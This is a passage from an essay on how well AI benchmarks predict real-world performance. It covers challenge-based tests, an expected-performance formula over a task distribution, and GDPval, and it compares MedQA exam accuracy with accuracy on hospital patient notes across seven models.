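Challenge-based tests became popular partly because they avoided such questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted common tasks in the late 1980s, turning attention from early researchers' grand claims about artificial intelligence to concrete problems that could be scored. *More than Marketing?* (2024) adds that cheap, frequent scoring let researchers see quickly whether a change had helped, and that clear goals made it easier for newcomers to join. Fields without a common test can have weak baselines, selective reporting and inconsistent evaluations, as *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports of scientific machine learning.

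A fixed test also makes a result harder to explain away. Two researchers who disagree about whether a system understands the library's rules can still agree that it answered 180 of 200 questions correctly. If its maker promised 95%, the system fell short, even if the maker says it has competence the test didn't show. Models may also keep their ranking when their scores change. *Position* (2025), which mostly criticizes the use of human tests for AI, discusses a study that recreated two well-known image-recognition tests and found this pattern. The paper limits this argument to models trained on the same data, a condition that today's language models don't meet.

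Challenge-based tests work best when the tester can draw items from the task the system will do. Suppose a company wants a system to sort its invoices. It can test the system on 400 invoices chosen at random from last year's. If the system sorts 95% of them correctly, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. As long as next year's invoices are similar, the company then knows roughly what accuracy to expect, without needing to know whether the system understands invoices.

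Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend a general version of this idea. They would evaluate a model *M* by its expected performance over a distribution *Q* of tasks,

*E*(*M*) = 𝔼ₜ∼𝑄 [*f*_M(*t*)],

where *f*_M(*t*) is the model's performance on task *t*. The formula doesn't assume any underlying intelligence. Dhar and colleagues add that an average isn't enough, because one model may fail only on hard tasks and another on easy ones, so testers should also report how success changes with difficulty. The weak point is *Q*. The company can get its distribution from its files, but nobody has a list of all the uses of language from which to draw a sample.

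*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing actual office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its tasks on their own work in 44 occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) then tested whether benchmarks generated for each occupation could predict models' GDPval scores, and found an average rank correlation of 0.67. According to Zhu, the study compared only ten models, and with ten, a single correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. GDPval is also a benchmark, so the result links one test to a more realistic test, not yet to actual work.

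Companies can also choose which scores to advertise. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results. A fixed score is hard to reinterpret, but it may not describe the model customers get.

### Medical exams and patient records

Medicine is a good field for testing predictive validity because hospitals keep records of real decisions. Alaa and colleagues used MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. They took physicians' notes from a large hospital and matched each question to ten notes in which the same drug or diagnosis was the right answer. Then they tested seven models on both the questions and the notes.

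Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the exam, *r* its accuracy on the records, and α its accuracy on the records that match questions it got right. If β is its accuracy on the remaining records, then

*r* = *a*α + (1 − *a*)β.

Alaa and colleagues report the first three, and β follows from them. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Exam (*a*) | Records (*r*) | Records, exam question right (α) | Records, exam question wrong (β) |
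|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 40 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

The models' ranking on the exam is practically unrelated to their ranking on real medical notes, so a hospital that chose a model by its exam score would have chosen badly. Llama 3 was second from last on the exam but did best on the notes. This is partly because GPT-4 often gave no answer when given the notes, possibly for reasons that had little to do with its medical knowledge. The exam also lists possible answers, and the notes contain many irrelevant details.

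To see whether a right answer on the exam predicts success on similar cases, it is more informative to compare α with β than with *r*, which already includes the cases counted in α. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer doesn't strongly predict success, because α is only slightly higher than *r*. But PMY MedLlama was about five times as likely to handle a case correctly if it had got the matching question right as if it had got it wrong. For most of these models, the exam helped predict which drugs and diagnoses they would get right, but it didn't help in choosing between models.

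The gap persists in newer models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models in Chinese. All scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on knowledge of medical guidelines, but between 0.18 and 0.45 on real-world laboratory scenarios. They were fairly good at finding the relevant facts about a patient, but poor at matching those facts to evidence or making recommendations.

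*KlinikeBench* (2026) gives models a simulated patient to question and examine. Diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%, but even the best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. A task counts as complete only if the model meets all its requirements, so errors on separate parts add up, as they did within the question families of Humanity's First Exam. The low figure matters because doctors have to get all the parts right, but it doesn't mean the models are bad at every part.

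*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) calls benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for predicting how a model will perform in use. That seems right for the exams. A model that doesn't know the guidelines is unlikely to apply them, but once every model scores above 97%, the exam no longer helps anyone choose between them.

### Competence-based tests by the same standards

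A competence-based test is meant to support a larger claim than a score on 200 questions, so it needs at least as much evidence. Its designers first have to decide what belongs to the domain. Branford and Kraft point out that an engineer and a cognitive scientist may mean different things by "mathematical ability", so designers should define the term for a particular purpose before they write a test. They also cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A designer who defines a domain from familiar examples can easily make the same mistake, and dividing the questions into families won't correct it.

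One solution is to borrow a definition that others have already agreed on. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) uses the American science standards for schools. It covers 12 areas at each of two school levels and divides the questions almost equally between recall, understanding of concepts, and application. This looks very much like a competence-based test, but Schroeder and colleagues say their scores show "performance" rather than "competence".

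The researchers' caution seems justified. The equal division between recall, concepts and application was their own choice. A language model wrote the questions, and three others checked them. They dropped any question on which the three checking models disagreed, which may have removed some of the harder ones. A former science teacher then reviewed the questions and found that they didn't match the standards perfectly. Even when a published standard defines the domain, designers still have to show that their questions represent it.

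Tests generated from templates have a similar limit. Even a random sample of generated ordering problems doesn't represent the ways people describe order in letters or news reports.

Separate scores for each question family also need checking. About 80% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reported scores for parts of the test. But if every model that is good at due dates is equally good at reservations, the separate scores add little information beyond the total. Designers could test this with the methods Desai and colleagues used, if they have results from enough models.

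There is little evidence on whether a benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks. The rules that won the recipe contest did much worse on instructions for furniture and make-up. Dhar and colleagues compared models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each have a new rule to discover, so memorised answers are little help. People did not reliably prefer the higher-scoring models in conversation, and those models were not reliably better at practical tasks such as answering programming questions. ARC-AGI doesn't cover a whole domain of knowledge, so it meets only half of the 2021 definition, but the result is a reason not to assume that success with new problems of one kind carries over to others.

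Designers of competence-based tests could check whether their scores predict performance in real use better than ordinary benchmark scores do. In the library example, they would test the same systems on both the help-desk questions and the invented borrowing histories, then have each system answer real readers for a month while a librarian marks the answers. If scores on the histories predicted the librarian's marks no better than scores on the help-desk questions did, the library would have no practical reason to pay for the more elaborate test.
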